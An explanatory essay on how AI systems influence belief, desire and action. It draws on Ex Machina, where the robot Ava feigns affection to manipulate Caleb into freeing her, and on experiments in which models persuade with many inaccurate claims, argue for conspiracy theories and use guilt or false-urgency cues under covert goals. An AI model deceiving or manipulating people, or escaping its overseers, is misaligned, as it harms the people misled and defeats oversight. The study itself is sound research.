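# How AI systems influence human desire and obedience: persuasion, manipulation, seduction and domination

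## What it means for a machine to influence what people want and do

A machine influences a person when it affects what that person believes, wants or does. The term is neutral and covers good advice as well as blackmail. A traffic light influences people in a small way. Chatbots and social robots do it through conversation. The large language models behind today's chatbots (AI systems trained on text to produce text) can supply evidence, flattery, emotional appeals and answers to objections within a few minutes. Psychologists measure these effects in experiments, philosophers argue about which kinds of influence wrong the person influenced, and political theorists ask what power they give to whoever controls the machine.

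### The case of Caleb

Alex Garland's 2014 film *Ex Machina* illustrates most of the difficulties. Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, spends a week at the remote house of its chief executive, Nathan, who has built a robot called Ava and keeps her locked in an apartment. Caleb's job is to judge whether Ava has a mind. Over several conversations, Ava tells him she longs to see the outside world and shows a romantic interest in him. During a power cut, which disables the cameras, she warns him that Nathan is a liar. Caleb then learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory, and finds footage of earlier robots in captivity. He rewrites the security system so the doors will open when the power fails. Ava gets out, kills Nathan, and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

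Caleb's change of heart was partly a matter of persuasion. Nathan had lied to him, the plan to wipe Ava was real, and a decent person might have freed her on those grounds alone. No one deceived Caleb about what Ava was, either. Garland says in WYPR's *More fear of human intelligence than artificial intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015) that she is "presented clearly as a machine". In the transcript Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan explains that the test is for Caleb to see that she is a robot and find out whether he still feels that she is conscious.

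If Ava deceived Caleb, it was about her feelings. Nathan tells Caleb that she only pretended to care for him. In *The Ascent of the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher George Dunn also interprets Ava as simulating friendship, vulnerability and romance without having any social emotions. Nathan is an unreliable source, but Ava's exit supports his account.

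Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the same plot and describes a man who falls prey to sly charm and serves as a mere means of escape. Manipulation is therefore the natural word. Seduction also fits, because Ava influences him through attraction. Domination is harder to apply, because Nathan keeps Ava locked up for most of the film.

### Belief, desire and action

Several of these answers can be true together, because more than one thing changed in Caleb. He came to believe that Nathan was dangerous and that Ava cared for him, he came to want her company and her freedom, and he rewrote the code. Belief, desire and action usually change together in a story like this one, but one can change without the others.

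A chatbot can change what a person believes, wants or does without changing the other two. Suppose a woman who never exercises thinks running ruins healthy knees. A chatbot explains that it usually does not, and she accepts this but still finds running dull and stays at home, so only her belief has changed. Suppose instead that she already knew the facts, but weeks of the chatbot's cheerful talk about early mornings in the park make her long for them. She has a new desire, but her beliefs are the same and she never gets up in time. Or suppose she already believed running was good for her and wanted to start, and the chatbot offers to schedule a run in her calendar for Tuesday at seven and message a friend. She runs on Tuesday, with the same beliefs and desires as before.

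The case of the new desire needs care because many wants depend on beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences shift as people interact with AI, describes preferences as layered. People want some things as ends and others as means, and they also have higher-order preferences about which of their motives should govern them. If the woman wants to run only to sleep better, and the chatbot convinces her that evening runs keep people awake, she will lose her wish to run because her belief about running has changed, but she will still want to sleep better. The term "preference change" is more useful for lasting shifts that a new belief doesn't explain.

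Experiments have found that AI can affect people's attitudes and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions across two studies. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

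Fifteen data points may be too few to detect a modest relationship, so that figure alone is weak evidence. Two other results make the gap more credible. The amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in attitudes (0.87) but not with signing. Attitudes also shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Those supporters resemble the woman with the calendar entry. However, the study does not separate belief from desire, because support for a petition involves both.

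Evidence about desire alone is more limited. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. People's stated desire for future AI companionship rose with relationship-seeking and peaked at a moderate level of it. As a behavioural test of attachment, participants could also spend time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant. A rating is a weaker measure than a choice that takes time, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that desire can change without a change in behaviour.

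### A map of the kinds of influence

Philosophers tend to define manipulation by comparing it with related kinds of influence. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, takes rational persuasion, deception and coercion as reference points and asks how manipulation relates to each. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents influencing one another, persuasion works on the target's reasoning, deception on its factual premises, and coercion on the downsides of its options. Nudging, a term from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, works on how a choice is presented. The table applies all five terms to a customer who asks a company's chatbot to cancel her subscription.

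| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons and evidence that she can inspect and reject | The chatbot shows her how often she used the service last year and what its rivals charge. |
| Deception | Causes a false belief on purpose | On the company's instructions, the chatbot tells her that the main rival has closed, which is untrue. |
| Coercion | Removes options, or makes them too costly, by force or threat | The chatbot threatens to delete her family photographs if she leaves. |
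| Nudging | Arranges the choice while leaving every option open | The page has "pause for a month" already ticked, and one click unticks it. |
| Manipulation | Gets round her reasoning or degrades it | The chatbot tells her how lonely it will be without her, so that guilt settles the matter. |

The last example is also deceptive if the chatbot feels nothing, and the border between deception and manipulation is among the disputed ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, classes deception as a special case of manipulation. Some philosophers go further and hold that all manipulation is a form of trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) has a good counterexample, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. Nagging is a standard case of manipulation,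 but this teenager hides nothing.

Writers also use the word "persuasion" differently. Akbulut and colleagues use it for any influence that aims to change beliefs or behaviour, so they count manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Most philosophers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion rather than with persuasion in general.

There is no agreed point at which increasing pressure turns manipulation into coercion. The encyclopedia describes a case from medical ethics in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with him. This looks like manipulation by pressure rather than coercion, because refusing would have been awkward but quite possible.

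Some influences do not work through reason, yet hardly anyone minds them. Cohen mentions smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview, and calling either manipulative would usually be absurd. Manipulation therefore cannot include every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and theories differ on what else it requires.

Nudges fall in this contested area. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Defenders of nudging reply that a surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. In response, the encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door. Some jostling on the train is inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. This seems right, though it does not prove that every deliberate framing is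 comparable to the shove. The same point applies to chatbots, since any answer has to put something first.

Two of the words that came up for Caleb, seduction and domination, are missing from the table. Seduction is influence that works by making the influencer, or what it offers, attractive, and it can be honest or dishonest. Domination is more a lasting condition than an act. Republican political philosophers use the word for being subject to another's inadequately checked power to interfere in one's choices. The critical theorists of the Frankfurt School use it for a social order that keeps people obedient by shaping what they need, want and think. Acts of influence are still relevant to domination in both senses because manipulation is itself a form of power, as Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics*.

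### The machine, the company and the social order

Ava is the obvious influence on Caleb. She spoke the words, and within the story she plainly has a purpose. It is less clear that an ordinary chatbot has a purpose, and according to some theories, manipulation requires intent.

The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target, such as time on the platform. It could end up using the same tactics a human manipulator would choose, without any intention behind them. One could say that this is not manipulation, or drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Klenk prefers to define manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer uses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons.

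Klenk adds that what happens to the victim does not depend on what the manipulator is. In Shakespeare's play, Iago talks Othello into murderous jealousy. If Iago had been a cyborg, the same thing would have been wrong with Othello's beliefs. On this account, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. This lets us judge what happened to Caleb before we settle what Ava is, but it leaves open who is responsible.

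Dunn does not think Ava should answer for her actions, any more than a lion should for eating a safari guide. The next candidate for responsibility is Nathan. He chose Caleb for his emotional profile, which he drew from Caleb's search data, according to Scraps from the Loft. He watched the supposedly private conversations on a hidden camera, and he experimented on an employee while hiding the experiment's real purpose. His real-world counterpart is the company that builds or deploys a system, and these are often different firms.

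A deployer's instructions can affect how often a model tries to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro under different instructions and counted the replies that contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear or false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained such cues when the instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when the model was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. Whoever writes the instructions is largely responsible for the higher figure. Responsibility for the lower figure is harder to assign, because no one asked for the cues, though someone gave the model a covert goal and someone trained it.

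The third candidate is the wider social order, in which companies and users act under pressures that none of them chose. Cohen writes that if consumerism is unavoidably manipulative, then the culture is manipulative at its core. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, remark that Othello's manipulator can be identified, whereas online it is often unclear who manipulated whom. In a chapter of that book, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt treat manipulation that results from maximising engagement as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to any one agent's plan. Dunn points to social isolation, which digital technology has helped deepen and which leads lonely people to turn to AI for company. Such explanations can be true and still understate everyone's responsibility, since a firm that exploits loneliness has made a choice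 even if it did not create the loneliness.

The moral verdict depends on who is doing the influencing. Asked whether Ava was the villain, Garland told Tangcay (2015), in *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina*, that she was the hero, a prisoner trying to escape. The encyclopedia quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that manipulation can be a normal response to incarceration, a quiet way for prisoners to fight back. Most philosophers think that manipulation is usually wrong but that strong enough reasons can outweigh the wrong, and a captive who faces erasure has very strong reasons. Those reasons justify deceiving Caleb better than they justify leaving him locked in at the end, when Nathan was already dead. Garland's defence is that the men had given her reason not to trust them fully. Nathan cannot use any of these defences, because he was the one holding her captive.

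When a chatbot tells a departing customer how lonely it will be, the complaint against the company depends on where the line came from. If the company wrote it, the complaint is dishonesty, as it would be against a salesman who lied. If the line emerged from training that rewarded long conversations, and nobody checked, the complaint is negligence. If every firm uses such lines because those that refuse lose customers, blaming one firm is fair but will not change much, and the case for a rule that binds them all becomes stronger.

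## Persuasion by information and argument

Researchers measure how well AI changes minds through conversation by asking people what they think of a policy, having a chatbot argue with them for about ten minutes, and asking again. Opinions move, often by around ten points on a hundred-point scale. This may not all be rational persuasion, because the most persuasive systems have also tended to be the least accurate.

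### How AI changes minds in conversation

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives a figure of more than 42,000 people. The two figures would be consistent if many people took part more than once.

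The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. Talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Personalized arguments and larger models, two common fears about AI persuasion, each had a small effect. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their existing views and reasons, added 0.4 points on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. A model small enough to run on a laptop improved from about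 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned the models one of eight strategies. Some came from the psychology of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density explained 44% of the variation in effects between the experimental conditions.

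This is a correlation, and its exact strength is uncertain. Instructing a model to use facts also doesn't always help. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four models in the United States and found no overall benefit. It helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly, but GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. Because this result concerns the instruction rather than the number of claims, it qualifies the earlier finding but doesn't overturn it.

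"Facts and evidence" here means checkable claims, whether or not they are true. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of human professionals, rated 81% of the claims in the British conversations as accurate. But accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. When told to use information, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

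The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of the persuasion. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model pressed for more and more information may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

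### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

A ten-point effect is easier to judge against what campaigns already achieve. In the first of their two American experiments, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign-style video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Both argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. The gap was similar for arguments against a higher minimum wage (13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video), but the video failed to load, so the researchers adapted its figure from an earlier study.

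All four models beat the advertisements, but the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so people spent far longer with them than with the video. An advertisement that held people's attention for as long might also have done better.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set up a closer contest, in which humans and AI systems used the same chat window. The paper, released in June 2026 and revised in November, covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether their partner was human. The table shows the first three experiments, which were about British policy. Effects are in percentage points, relative to a non-political chat.

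| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants (first experiment) | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament (first experiment) | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters (first experiment) | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
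| 43 of the same debaters after coaching (second experiment) | About eight more hours of preparation with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers (third experiment) | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue for the same ones. For the second experiment, a coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

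The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is better evidence for the role of information than the earlier correlations, because the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could write. But length and speed changed along with the number of claims, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The rules also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with a file of good answers might do better than these debaters.

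The fourth experiment tested canvassers on fundraising, which is closer to their usual work than debating policy. Eighteen canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. This result adds evidence about action that the policy debates could not provide, because the petition experiments had shown that the conversations that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act. However, the sums were tiny, and a bonus is easier to give away than money people already have.

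### Arguing for a falsehood

If people are persuaded by the sheer number of claims, a false conclusion may be as easy to argue for as a true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

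In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had almost the same effects. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

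With a short instruction to use only accurate arguments, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, but it remained about as good at lowering belief. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it followed its instructions, it raised belief by only 64% as much as before.

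A rule against false statements helps a great deal, but the remaining effect shows that a model can follow it and still mislead people. It can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice known as paltering, which checking claims one by one can miss. Even without the instruction, most of what the models told people in support of the theories was accurate.

Four newer models responded very differently when Costello and colleagues gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build capable models that resist such instructions, but not all of them had done so by early 2026.

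Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also more careful in public than in private. When they were asked to write a social media post, the share willing to post one supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it had much less effect, even with the models that had raised belief most.

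### Is a torrent of claims rational persuasion?

Suppose a chatbot sends a voter thirty relevant claims about a housing policy in ten minutes. Eight are false, but she does not notice, and she changes her mind. This would count as successful persuasion in the experiments, since they measure how far opinion moves. But it is rational persuasion only if she can inspect and reject the claims.

The voter's change of mind was arguably rational. She heard reasons relevant to the question, and she could have objected or left. Persuasion can also be rational when some of the claims are false. A doctor who honestly cites a study that later proves wrong has still given the patient a reason. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of how understood they felt. This suggests that the content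 of the messages accounted for much of their persuasive effect.

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments also support this view. Once people learned which claims were false, their belief in the theory fell below where it had started. They could still follow evidence, but the AI had given them bad evidence, which looks more like deception than an influence that bypasses reasoning. This result is not conclusive, because the correction also revealed that the AI had misled people, and some may have dropped the theory out of distrust or annoyance.

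Someone given thirty claims in ten minutes will struggle to inspect them, because that leaves only twenty seconds to read and check each one. In the contests with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People were free to reject false claims, but they apparently could not tell which ones were false.

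People may also put less effort into arguing back when they know they are talking to a machine, which makes them less likely to find the weak points in a case. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants argued with a language model about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed the model was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they tended to think that an AI has no real opinion or cannot change the one it has.

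Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why the number of claims matters, but their data do not distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a given person finds convincing, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The voter is responding to the claims themselves in the first two cases, but to how many there are in the third. Relying on the number of claims can be a sensible shortcut with a human expert, who needs to know a subject well to produce thirty points about it, but a language model can produce thirty points for almost any position.

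The voter's case is therefore best described as an attempt at rational persuasion that falls short of the standard. She is reasoning, but she has no practical way to check the claims she is reasoning from. Fewer claims, with sources and time to look them up, would bring the conversation much closer to the standard, and if she still changed her mind, it would be fair to call it rational persuasion. The people behind the chatbot deceived her if they wanted her to believe the false claims. If they only wanted results and never checked the claims, they were negligent, which is how Klenk understands manipulation. The experiments discussed here were not designed to distinguish these cases, whereas Google DeepMind looked for manipulative cues directly in its experiments.

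### Outside the laboratory

If AI can beat champion debaters, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its persuasive effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such effects and that success in studies has not carried over to the real world. Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, saying only that AI probably does not out-persuade professionals outside the lab.

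The most common explanation is attention. In the contests with experts, a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however widespread AI becomes. Participants in the *Science* study did continue for seven turns when two were enough to earn their fee, so the conversations were not a chore, but these people had already signed up for a survey.

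Reaching people also costs money, which reduces the savings from cheap arguments. Simon cites an earlier estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving roughly a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it would not transform politics.

Competition is another reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. In most experiments, participants hear one side and the control group hears neither. During an election, both parties can use similar models, and voters also hear from friends, journalists and advertisers. Even if each conversation is as persuasive as it was in the experiments, the effects might cancel out and leave public opinion almost unchanged. When one message does win, it may be because more people saw it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that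 digital messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. They add that when both sides have the same models, the advantage may pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for, which makes persuasive ability a form of power.

The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the expert contests were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people who had discussed Save the Children received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much they gave. A campaign could partly avoid this by holding its conversations in the last week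 before a vote, but to change opinions for longer, it would probably have to repeat them.

So far, little evidence supports the further suggestion that people will learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Tomaino's participants changed their minds more when they knew the arguments came from AI.

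The effects may still exist but have gone unnoticed because AI persuasion is too new or too poorly measured. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Measuring the effect of these conversations would require a comparable group of people who did not have them, and outside an experiment there usually isn't one. Linch adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

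This reply undermines Tadepalli's flat "no", but the silence is still some evidence. If AI were moving whole electorates by ten points for months at a time, opinion polls would very likely have picked it up. But polls could easily miss a one-point shift, which could decide a close election, or a larger shift on a question that no pollster asks.

Some systems also face smaller obstacles than others. A campaign has to hold a stranger's attention for a quarter of an hour, but an assistant that someone consults every day already has that person's attention and can return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them. Until that is known, single conversations with strangers will be a poor guide to how persuasive a familiar chatbot can be.

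## Manipulation

In the persuasion experiments, any change of mind counted as a success, however the AI brought it about. People who call an influence manipulative are criticising its method, but they use the word for very different methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics commonly called manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, threats to sulk and making people doubt their own judgement. Only some of these depend on lies. None of them bypasses reasoning completely, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine.

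Suppose a father asks an electronics shop's chatbot for a laptop for his daughter's homework and says he can spend £400. The chatbot replies that parents often regret buying a cheap model once their child starts to fall behind, and that only two of the £700 model are left. In fact, the warehouse has forty. The father worries and buys the £700 laptop. Most people would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulative.

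### Three theories

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. To manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if they are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The father does not know about the forty laptops, and he may not realise that the chatbot is playing on his worry.

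On this theory, people feel played when they discover manipulation because they did not understand their own motives at the time. The theory also distinguishes between kinds of nudges. Nutrition labels work openly and help people reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria relies on a bias that customers don't notice, so Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

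Some manipulation is open. A mother tells her grown-up son that if he goes skiing, she will spend Christmas alone, as usual. He knows what she is doing and resents it, but he cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is usually trying to hide the tactic and failing. They say that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. But the mother may not be trying to hide anything, and her tactic works. The example also counts against the philosopher Radim Belohrad's view that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, because the son knows his mother's intention too.

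Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have their own standards. A belief should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. To manipulate someone, on Noggle's account, is to try to make them fall short of such standards. He calls the result a "faulty mental state", a phrase that Akbulut and colleagues adopt in their own definition. The father's belief about the stock is false and his worry is excessive. The son's guilt is probably greater than a skiing holiday deserves. Noggle fits pressure such as nagging into his theory by arguing that it works only when people act against their own better judgement, which is also a fault.

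Klenk objects that a manipulated belief need not be faulty. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. Noggle has the reasonable reply that a true belief resting on planted evidence is still defective, like the right time read from a stopped clock.

A harder case is that of a man who promised his dying brother that he would support a hospice, and never did. A fundraiser finds this out and brings it up, because guilty people give more. The man's guilt fits the facts, and giving to the hospice is a sensible response to it. Nothing about his state of mind is faulty, yet he could fairly say that the fundraiser had used him.

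Klenk's own theory explains that complaint. He holds that manipulators choose a method because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. The fundraiser happened to use a true story, but would have used a false one if it had raised more. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk called the manipulator's attitude carelessness in *(Online) Manipulation*, but *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference, because "carelessness" made people think of laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

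Klenk's definition is too broad, although indifference is a natural charge against software that a company has tuned to sell. A barrister who cares only about winning will offer sound legal arguments to a judge who responds only to those, because they work. Read literally, Klenk's definition makes this manipulation, even though the judge hears only good reasons. The same could be true of the debaters who competed for prizes by changing people's minds. Klenk could accept this result, having already allowed that flirting may involve some trivial injustice. The theory would remain consistent, but "manipulative" would become a much milder criticism.

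### Four questions about one sale

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't defend any one definition, and it focuses mainly on manipulation that a system's designers did not plan. The laptop sale shows how each dimension works and where it has problems.

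A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can show this in a diagram, with arrows leading from the system's actions to its reward. If a path along these arrows passes through the customer's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. If the developers rewarded the chatbot for the value of each sale, the diagram would contain such a path, because the remark about regret makes the father worry and the worry makes him spend more. However, a system may not act on an incentive, and it can also manipulate without one. For example, the chatbot might be imitating sales patter, which is common in the text that language models learn from.

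Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. One way to look for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If the shop told the chatbot to clear its stock of the £400 model, and the warnings about children falling behind promptly stopped, that would suggest planning. If the chatbot kept giving the same warnings whatever it was selling, they would look more like a fixed response. Researchers have not agreed on how much planning is enough to count as intent.

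Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The father knows that the shop wants to sell him something, but not that the stock figure is false. Asking him what he noticed would be an imperfect test, because the question might prompt him to report an influence. Even the designers may not understand the system's strategy. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that people who are aware of an influence and do not agree to it are coerced rather than manipulated. That seems wrong in the case of the son who cancelled his skiing trip, because he could still have gone.

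Measuring harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the chatbot's remarks, the father might have bought the £400 laptop and been happy with it, or gone to another shop where a salesman talked him into spending £900. If the £700 laptop lasts twice as long as the £400 one, he may even be better off. Choosing the right comparison is difficult, and deciding which changes in a person are bad requires value judgements that people will dispute. Some apparent cases of manipulation are also not clearly harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people do not bother to change it, and some would call this beneficial manipulation.

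The false stock figure misleads him regardless of the remark about regret. That remark is harder to judge because it may well be true of some parents, and whether it is manipulative depends on why the chatbot made it.

### Can a machine manipulate anyone?

Some people argue that machines cannot manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires intention and machines have no intentions. On this view, when manipulation happens through a chatbot, the manipulator is a person using it. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson respond to this argument in their chapter "Manipulative Machines". *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* is a short version of their case.

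They reject the claim that manipulation requires intention, but they recognize that dropping this requirement alone would make the definition too broad. In their example, someone triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. This influence bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the person has not manipulated him. A theory that doesn't require intention must therefore count what algorithms do as manipulation but exclude Daniel's case. They concede that if no theory can do this, we may not really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us, but they are optimistic that a revised theory will work.

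One possibility is to require that the influence be non-accidental, as *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes. An influence can be non-accidental without anyone intending it. Some orchids look like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry off their pollen. No one planned this resemblance, but the orchids have it because it attracts the males. Similarly, if training reinforced the chatbot's remark about regret because it sold laptops, the chatbot makes the remark because of its effect on parents. But the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the other person behaved as they did.

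Human cases also count against a strict requirement of intention. Someone who sulks whenever they don't get their way may never have thought of it as a tactic. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. Her view still requires an aim, and one could argue that machines have none.

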